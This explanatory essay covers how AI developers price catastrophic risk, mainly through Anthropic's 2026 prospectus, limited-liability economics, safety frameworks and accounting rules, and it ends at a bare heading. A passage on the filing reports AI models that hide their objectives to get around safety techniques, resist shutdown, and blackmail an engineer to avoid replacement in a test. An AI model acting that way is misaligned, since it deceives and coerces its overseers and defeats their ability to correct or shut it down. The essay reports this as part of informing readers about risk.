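# How AI companies price catastrophic risk, and how commercial pressure affects their safety commitments

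## What does it mean for a firm to price a catastrophe?

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A little over three weeks later Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

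Buyers of those shares may have thought such a catastrophe too unlikely to matter, or they may have expected to lose little if it happened. An outsider can't tell which without some understanding of how a catastrophe could affect a company's finances, and who bears the losses when it doesn't.

### Expected cost, and whose cost it is

An uncertain loss is usually priced at its expected cost, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected cost is 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million a year. A developer that bore the whole cost, and cared only about expected cost, would pay up to $200 million a year for a precaution that removed the danger.

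For AI, both the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the loss are hard to estimate. Ten years without an accident are about 99% likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and about 90% likely if it is 1 in 100, so such a record barely helps distinguish the two, although the higher chance implies ten times the expected cost. People rely on judgement instead. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. As for the size of the loss, the cost of repairing a damaged power grid can be estimated, but human extinction has no agreed dollar value.

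The example also leaves open who pays the $200 million a year. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm and is not included in its prices. If nobody can make the developer pay for the accident, the whole $200 million is an externality. Neither the owners nor the customers bear it, and the product sells for less than its full cost.

If the courts instead hold the developer fully responsible, its owners' losses are still capped by limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. A $200 billion judgment would wipe out the $50 billion company, and the victims, their insurers or the taxpayer would bear the remaining $150 billion of damage. The owners' expected cost is then 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year, a quarter of the total expected cost.

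For pricing purposes, catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that the firm causing it could not pay for it, such as mass casualties or damage in the trillions of dollars. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Lawmakers have drawn the line much lower. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law usually known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of the following:

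- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale and could pay a $1 billion claim from the proceeds. A large developer could therefore pay the full cost of some incidents that count as catastrophic under California law.

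### Where a catastrophe could enter a firm's decisions

When a firm makes a decision, it can treat a possible catastrophe as a number that a large enough profit can outweigh, or as a constraint that rules out some options whatever the profit. There are eight places to look for one or the other.

- Managers decide what to build partly from internal projections of revenue and cost, where a catastrophe could appear as a scenario with a probability attached.
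- Published accounts can carry a future loss as a liability, but US accounting rules call for this only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.
- Risk disclosures put the danger into words: a company that wants to sell shares on Wall Street has to tell investors what could hurt their investment, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains, and these "risk factors" normally come without a probability or an amount.
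- An insurer that covers a loss charges roughly its expected cost plus a margin, so an insurance premium is an outsider's estimate of the risk, up to the limit of the policy.
- Expected legal damages are the chance that victims sue and win, multiplied by what a court would award them and the company could pay.
- Investors who fear losing everything demand a higher return for holding the shares, which means that they pay less today for the same forecast profits.
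- Regulation can forbid an activity, require a precaution before it, or attach a fine to it.
- The firm's own promises can tie its hands, for instance where it has said that it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place.

These channels affect one another. If a new law lets victims sue, expected damages rise, the insurer raises its premium, and the firm includes the higher premium in its accounts and projections. The promises are the least familiar of the eight channels to people outside the field, and AI companies have made many of them.

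### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise about safety that no law requires it to make or keep. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei made one on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, saying the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". A promise in this form is a unilateral commitment because it binds the company whatever its rivals do, while a conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals act likewise or it is far enough ahead of them.

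The most detailed promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day. Many of them publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September.

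METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how a typical framework works. The company first names a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model would pose severe risk. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Staff then test models against the threshold, typically before release and also during training and afterwards. When a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. It also restricts what users can get the model to do. If these safeguards are not good enough, the company has committed to halt.

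The halting clause is where a framework becomes a constraint in the sense above, and not every company has written one. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, all included safeguards on deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The difference between the two can matter a good deal. OpenAI distinguishes a "High" level of capability, at which a model needs safeguards before release, from a "Critical" level, at which it needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. A company that halts only deployment can go on training a model and using it in-house. (METR's comparison covers the texts of that date, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.)

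More companies adopted safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, an international meeting at which sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published the promised framework by December 2025. Six had not, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

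A precisely worded framework binds a company more firmly than a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' frameworks and found the commitments too vague for readers to easily predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would still have scored only 54%, triple the median.

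Governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments until California's SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law now requires any "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. The term covers a company that has used, or set out to use, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The company still largely decides what it commits to, because it chooses its own thresholds and may change the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

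### The companies and their owners

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also published frameworks. At the end of 2026, each of these companies is either listed on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy its shares; private, raising money from investors it chooses; or a unit inside a larger group.

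| Developer | Ownership, late 2026 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Private; aims to list in the first half of 2027 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Listed; AI is one business among several | Frontier AI Framework |
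| Microsoft | Listed; AI is one business among several | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | Listed; AI is one business among several | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Risk Management Framework |

Anthropic is the first company on a stock exchange whose main business is frontier models. It sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, and existing shareholders sold the rest, Hürriyet Daily News reported. It raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors. Those investors were Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some of Anthropic's rivals and suppliers are therefore also its shareholders. Amodei and his six co-founders together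 own about 10% of the company. Anthropic can put the money it raised toward its nearly $900 billion in commitments for computing power. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

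OpenAI has so far paid for its growth without going public. It lost $39 billion in 2025 and has raised money from large technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The Japanese investment group SoftBank is among its biggest backers, and its total investment was due to reach about $65 billion by October 2026, as The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported in June. OpenAI raised $122 billion during 2026. On 1 December it was still seeking up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had extended the deadline for investors to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more.

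The other developers can draw on a parent company or on older lines of business. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes, and SpaceX's listing raised $75 billion, a total that later rose to $86 billion. Investors can't buy shares in Google DeepMind or xAI alone and have to buy Alphabet or SpaceX instead.

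Many investors in AI companies also own shares in many other industries. A pension fund may hold stakes in Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as in the banks, hospitals and power companies that a large cyberattack would damage. Such a fund is a diversified owner, an investor that holds shares across the whole economy and so loses money when one company harms the others.

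## Why can a catastrophe cost a firm less than it costs everyone else?

Limited liability gives shareholders less reason than everyone else has to prevent an accident that could do more damage than their company is worth. This is known as the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't enforce a judgment for money that a company doesn't have. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modeled it mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

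### How a cap on losses reduces care

In the model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident happens with probability p(x). More care makes the accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The accident causes harm L, which is greater than the firm's assets y.

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

A firm that has to pay for any accident it causes, and that looks only at its own expected cost, minimises this instead:

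x + p(x) × y

For society, another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected harm, p(x) × L, by more than a dollar. The firm can lose only its assets, y, so it stops when another dollar no longer lowers p(x) × y by more than a dollar. It stops sooner because y is smaller than L. The fewer assets a firm has, the less care it takes, and a firm with few enough assets takes none.

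In this invented example, a developer's shares are worth $1.5 trillion, close to Anthropic's valuation at its listing. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that its model causes an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. A safety measure costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Expected yearly loss without the measure | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
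| Expected yearly loss with the measure | $5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Yearly gain from the measure | $5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Gain minus the $3 billion cost | +$2 billion | −$2.25 billion |

The measure is worth buying for society and not for the shareholders, even though the courts in this example hold the company fully responsible.

Victims might collect much less than $1.5 trillion, because most of an AI developer's value lies in expected future profits, and an accident on this scale would probably destroy many of those profits before any court ruled. The shareholders' incentive stays the same, since they lose $1.5 trillion either way. The fear of losing customers or a good reputation can't close the gap, because those losses are also part of the $1.5 trillion. A higher valuation would help. If the company were worth more than $6 trillion, halving the risk would save its shareholders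 more than $3 billion a year, and they would want the measure.

The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the accidents it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. If courts required the $3 billion measure, buying it would save the shareholders their entire expected loss of $1.5 billion a year instead of half of it. They still wouldn't buy it unless the company were worth more than $3 trillion.

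Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, replied that if care costs money, strict liability can lead firms to take more care than a negligence rule does. Care becomes cheaper under strict liability partly because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. This effect hardly matters for rare accidents, and in the example it is worth about $1.5 million a year.

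A firm that can't pay for its accidents may also take on activities that it shouldn't. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power plant, where an accident could cost billions. Suppose that the AI developer's model earns $5 billion a year and benefits nobody else. Without the safety measure, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, so society would be better off without the model. The shareholders bear only $1.5 billion of that harm, so they will want to run it. Safety rules can make the firm more careful, but they don't charge it for the harm that remains. Shavell later analysed two remedies that might do so, compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

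### Harm that never comes back to the firm

In the example so far, victims have known whom to sue. But a criminal might use one company's model to find weaknesses in hospital software and another's to write the attack, under false names with both, so that victims can't trace the harm to either company. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the injurer who can't pay from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody identifies. If victims could trace the harm to the developer only half the time, the shareholders' gain from the safety measure would drop from $0.75 billion to $0.375 billion. Untraceable harm also weakens a large company's incentive to prevent small accidents, even though it could easily pay for them.

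Courts wouldn't make a developer pay for some harms, even when those harms can be traced to its actions. If one company's release pushes its rivals to hurry, and a rival's model then causes an accident, the first company has contributed to the accident. The legal think tank LawAI has published an argument that holding the first company liable for such effects would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

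Distance in space and time has a similar effect. A developer earns its revenue from present customers, but an engineered virus would also kill people in countries where the developer sells nothing and where victims would struggle to enforce a claim against it. People who aren't born yet can't sue, buy shares or vote. The developer also doesn't collect most of the value created when a laboratory uses its AI model to find a cure. That is a reason for society to want more useful AI, but it doesn't encourage the developer to make its models safer.

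Managers may care even less about a rare accident than shareholders do. If the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, an executive who stays for five years has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it happen. Skipping the $3 billion measure raises profits every year, along with any bonus tied to them. Her shares would lose value only if investors noticed the extra danger and valued the company less because of it. She may therefore reject even a precaution that would be worth the money to long-term shareholders.

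If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case, so legal liability for it adds nothing to the firm's expected cost. This matters a great deal if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, in which victims could not hold the company or its insurers to account.

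### Evidence from industrial pollution

No AI developer has yet faced a claim larger than its assets, so the best evidence on whether firms behave as Shavell's model predicts comes from other industries. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) examines how American factories handled toxic waste after a court ruling gave their parent companies more protection from liability.

Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency can make those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, but the agency has claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of those claims.

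When a subsidiary can't pay, the agency may try to collect from the parent company. Until 1998, its chances depended on where the factory was. Appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while courts elsewhere required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that ordinary control was not enough and that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling gave parent companies with factories in the stricter regions the protection that those with factories elsewhere already had.

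Akey and Appel used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how emissions changed in the two sets of regions between 1994 and 2003. Anything that affected both sets equally, such as a national recession, does not affect the result. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each, and let them compare factories that had the same parent or used the same chemical.

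Factories whose parent companies gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, by the study's main estimates. The increase was about 17% where the parent was listed on a stock exchange. Factories without a parent company, which the ruling couldn't affect, showed no increase. Releases rose even though another federal law still regulated how operating factories disposed of toxic waste.

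Increased production explains little of the factories' extra pollution, because output and employment barely changed. But changes to production processes that reduce pollution became at least 15% less common. These results fit the part of Shavell's theory about care but don't support the part about excessive activity. Akey and Appel's explanation is that controlling ground pollution mostly requires up-front spending on equipment, which doesn't affect the cost of producing one more unit. Investors seem to have noticed the ruling's value to parent companies. Around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parents with the most factories in the affected regions gained about 1% more than other parents' shares, with no further gain when the Court announced its decision.

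The size of the increase in pollution is less certain than these percentages suggest. About 85% of the entries in the data record no ground emissions, so Akey and Appel added one to each amount before taking its logarithm. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, showed that this common technique produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. The 5% to 9% is a change relative to the average logarithm, and it doesn't translate directly into pounds of waste.

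Two results that don't rely on the technique support the same conclusion. Pollution-reducing changes declined, and factories with listed parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. The corresponding estimate for all factories was smaller and not reliably different from zero. *Apex Oil*, a 2008 ruling in the opposite direction, made it harder for companies to shed some environmental liabilities in bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that affected companies close to bankruptcy then polluted less.

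Akey and Appel's results are also relevant to how far ahead managers look. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid, and in parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A company short of cash can save money on pollution control today, and may no longer exist when the cleanup is due years later. The effect was also stronger where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as the value of stock options does. An option gains value from a large rise in the share price, but its holder can't lose more than the option is worth. Akey and Appel warn that these groups of companies also differ in other ways, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

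The percentages can't be applied to AI, because toxic waste is common and regulators measure it, while an AI catastrophe would be rare and could be thousands of times more expensive. The legal structure may still be relevant. If a group such as Alphabet or SpaceX runs its AI business through a separate subsidiary, victims can normally collect only from the subsidiary's assets, which may be much smaller than the group's.

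### What prevention is worth to society

The $10 trillion of harm in the worked example was invented. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate what the public stands to lose in the worst case, human extinction. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

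For the whole country, avoiding a 1% chance of extinction would thus be worth more than a year's GDP, or over $31 trillion. A 1% chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company costs its shareholders an expected $15 billion. On this rough comparison, the American public has about 2,000 times as much at stake as the shareholders have in their shares.

How much a society should spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. They spend on safety until another dollar lowers the risk by an amount they value less than a dollar of consumption. His main case assumes that:

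- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it;
- spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%;
- an average American's life is worth $10 million;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

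Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose and are not measured probabilities. The most doubtful input is how effectively spending reduces the risk, for which there is hardly any evidence. If spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount is zero.

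Jones puts more weight on the need to spend more than on an exact figure. In slides from August 2025, he described $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. By January 2026 he was putting the right amount at 1% of US GDP or more, over $310 billion a year, though he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact number, only that it was far more than anyone was spending. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of future generations.

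These are estimates of what prevention is worth to a whole society, and they don't imply that AI companies should pay for all of it. But a company that counts only its shareholders' losses leaves out nearly all of the value Jones measures.

### Would fear for their own lives make founders careful?

The founders and employees of AI companies would die in an extinction along with everyone else. This gives them a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on courts or share prices, and it applies even though legal liability fails in that case.

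This kind of self-interest covers their own lives, and perhaps their families'. Suppose the accident in the worked example would kill everyone, and the $3 billion measure still cuts its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.05%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $5,000 a year to each person. For a company with 10,000 employees, the total is $50 million a year, a sixtieth of the measure's cost. The benefit would cover the cost if the company counted the lives of at least 600,000 people.

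This arithmetic may underestimate how willing a founder who controls the company is to spend on safety, because most of the money belongs to other shareholders. If she owns 1% of the shares, her share of the cost is $30 million out of a fortune of $15 billion. She might well pay that to lower her own chance of dying, even if she cared about nobody else. But self-preservation gives her little reason to prevent a catastrophe she expects to survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals on another continent.

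People who want to live may still accept a risk of extinction if they expect to gain enough from AI. Jones has calculated how much extinction risk a purely selfish person would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Someone who values every doubling of consumption equally would accept a 33% risk. People who care less about getting richer once they are comfortable would accept 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept about 25%, because they would be trading one way of dying for another. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. A successful founder also stands to gain far more than the average person, and so could accept a gamble that most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

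Beliefs about the odds also differ. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. A founder who thinks the risk is one in a million has almost no selfish reason to pay for safety, however much she values her life. People who consider the danger very high may also be less likely to start an AI company, though some do, such as Amodei, who puts it at 10% to 25%.

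Even a founder who shares Amodei's estimate may decide to continue. Jones told Gilson that each company thinks slowing down alone would change little, and that it may be safer than its rivals. A founder who believes this can fear extinction and still see no way to make herself safer by stopping.

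## Do catastrophic outcomes appear in AI companies' accounts and projections?

Under US accounting rules, a company that believes its product might cause a catastrophe usually cannot record a cost for that catastrophe in its published accounts.

Investors may see three kinds of document about an AI company, each subject to its own legal rule. The accounts state what the company has earned, what it owns and what it owes. Risk factors, in a prospectus or an annual report, describe what could harm the value of the shares. Projections forecast revenue and costs for years ahead, and companies often show them only to selected investors.

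### Why the accounts leave a catastrophe out

US companies follow accounting standards written by a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Its standard on loss contingencies dates from 1975 and covers situations that may or may not end in a loss, such as a lawsuit that no court has decided yet. A company records the loss in its accounts only if both of these conditions hold:

- it is probable that the company had already incurred a liability, or that one of its assets had lost value, by the date of the accounts;
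- the company can reasonably estimate the amount.

"Probable" means the loss is likely, which accountants often take to mean a chance of at least about 70%. If the chance is lower but more than slight, the company describes the loss in the notes to the accounts, with an estimate if it can make one. If the chance is slight, the company generally doesn't have to mention it.

This differs from pricing a loss at its expected cost. Suppose a company faces two lawsuits. It has a 90% chance of losing the first, which would cost $100 million, and a 30% chance of losing the second, which would cost $10 billion. The expected costs are $90 million and $3 billion. The company records $100 million for the first lawsuit, but it records nothing for the second and only describes it in the notes.

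A future AI catastrophe fails the test whatever its probability, because it hasn't happened and so the company doesn't owe anybody anything for it. Managers who were 90% sure that one of their models would cause a disaster in 2029 still couldn't record the cost in their 2026 accounts. The standard explicitly rules out recording a loss for general business risks, even uninsured ones. Even an insurer that sells hurricane cover can't record a liability for next year's hurricanes.

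In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. This cost does meet the conditions, because the downloads had already happened and the amount was known.

The accounts also exclude the loss that shareholders would suffer. A company doesn't owe its shareholders the market value of their shares, so it never records a fall in that value as a liability.

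### The $72 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts contain one very large loss, which arose mostly because the company became more valuable. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million.

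Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the shares its lenders can expect are worth more, so the company must record a larger debt. The increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, argues that readers should treat the notes as shares and ignore the loss. On that view, Anthropic is profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the half-year.

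Anthropic updated these figures on 2 November, when it amended its prospectus. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of the notes and other instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Revenue over the same months was $33.2 billion, and the operating loss was $1.26 billion.

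Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the nine-month figures are unaudited.

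The notes are one item in the accounts that fear of a catastrophe could affect. Anthropic records them at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them today. If investors became more afraid of a disaster and valued the company lower, the recorded debt to the lenders would shrink and Anthropic would, perversely, record a gain.

### What a risk factor has to contain

Companies disclose risk factors under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules. The item requires them to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and to explain concisely how each risk affects the company or the securities on sale.

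A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that, for an event that may never happen, materiality depends on both the event's probability and its size. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be large enough, so human extinction can belong in a company's risk factors even though its accounts can't include it. Item 105 doesn't require the company to give a probability or an amount.

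Companies have a reason to warn about more risks than they must. Investors who lose money can sue over a false or misleading statement in a prospectus, but their case is weaker if the company warned them of the risk. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

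Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, according to the Associated Press's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors* (2026), or 94 by Nolan's count. They filled 80 of the 261 pages in an earlier draft that reached reporters in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Many of those pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff, finding enough computing power and relying on a few large customers, so Anthropic wrote less about catastrophes than the page count suggests.

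### How Anthropic describes the dangers

Anthropic wrote about three main ways its models could cause great harm. The first is misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

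Reports differ on whether Anthropic's models have already shown the blackmail its IPO filing warns about. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* took the warning to concern only advanced future systems. But DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic reported "behavior resembling blackmail" and attempts to resist shutdown in tests of its own models. The DMNews account is consistent with Anthropic's May 2025 report that Claude Opus 4, in an invented test scenario, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

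Misuse is another danger. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It added that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them and might do so again.

The remaining danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. A flaw in one model could therefore pass into the next, where it would be hard to find and fix, and new models might arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them.

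The November amendment made this warning more urgent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a point at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and reaching that point would trigger extra safety rules. Rijo quotes new wording that the company "may imminently meet" the definition, based partly on its internal estimates. But Mowshowitz says that self-improvement is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

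Whatever the danger, Anthropic goes on to describe the harm to its own business, as Item 105 requires.

| What might happen | Harm that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| Models improve too fast for adequate safety measures | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, a damaged reputation |
| People believe that a model manipulates them | Public concern, scrutiny by regulators, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, even if nobody comes to harm |
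| Another developer's AI causes a serious incident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, public backlash, sweeping regulation |
| The public comes to accept that AI models are sentient | Regulation, public pressure and campaigns that restrict the company's operations |

In the first three cases, the harm reaches shareholders through customers, courts and regulators. The table has no row for extinction because none of these would exist afterwards.

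The passages that the Associated Press, ABC News, CBS News, IBTimes UK, DMNews and Nolan quoted from the filing give no probability for a catastrophe and no dollar amount for the damage. Anthropic came closest to giving an amount when it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. An investor can infer from this that the loss could be very large, but not whether its probability is nearer to one in ten or one in a million.

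### What other AI companies tell their shareholders

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, according to the Associated Press. Those 38 pages also cover its rocket business, and the page count doesn't indicate what SpaceX wrote about AI.

Item 105 applies to annual reports as well as prospectuses, so it also covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, whose shares have traded for years. In the reports they filed in 2025, all three warned that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate output, which could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a damaged reputation. None raised the possibility of human extinction.

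In 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Amodei signed it too. The three companies were subject to the same rule as Anthropic, and two of them had senior executives with similar concerns, but they reached a different view of what their shareholders needed to read.

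The size of each company's other businesses may explain part of the difference. If a serious incident forced every developer to withdraw its models for a year, Anthropic would lose nearly all its revenue, while Alphabet would still sell advertising. But extinction would be equally bad for both companies' shareholders, so other revenue doesn't explain why Anthropic mentioned it. Anthropic had talked about extinction so often that leaving it out would have looked odd and might have given shareholders grounds to sue.

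OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and then postponed it, so the public can't read its risk factors. In 2023 it gave investors in its for-profit arm an unusual warning, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody knows what role money will play once AI can do most human work. That warning is about what happens if AI succeeds, and it assumes that investors survive.

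### Forecasts

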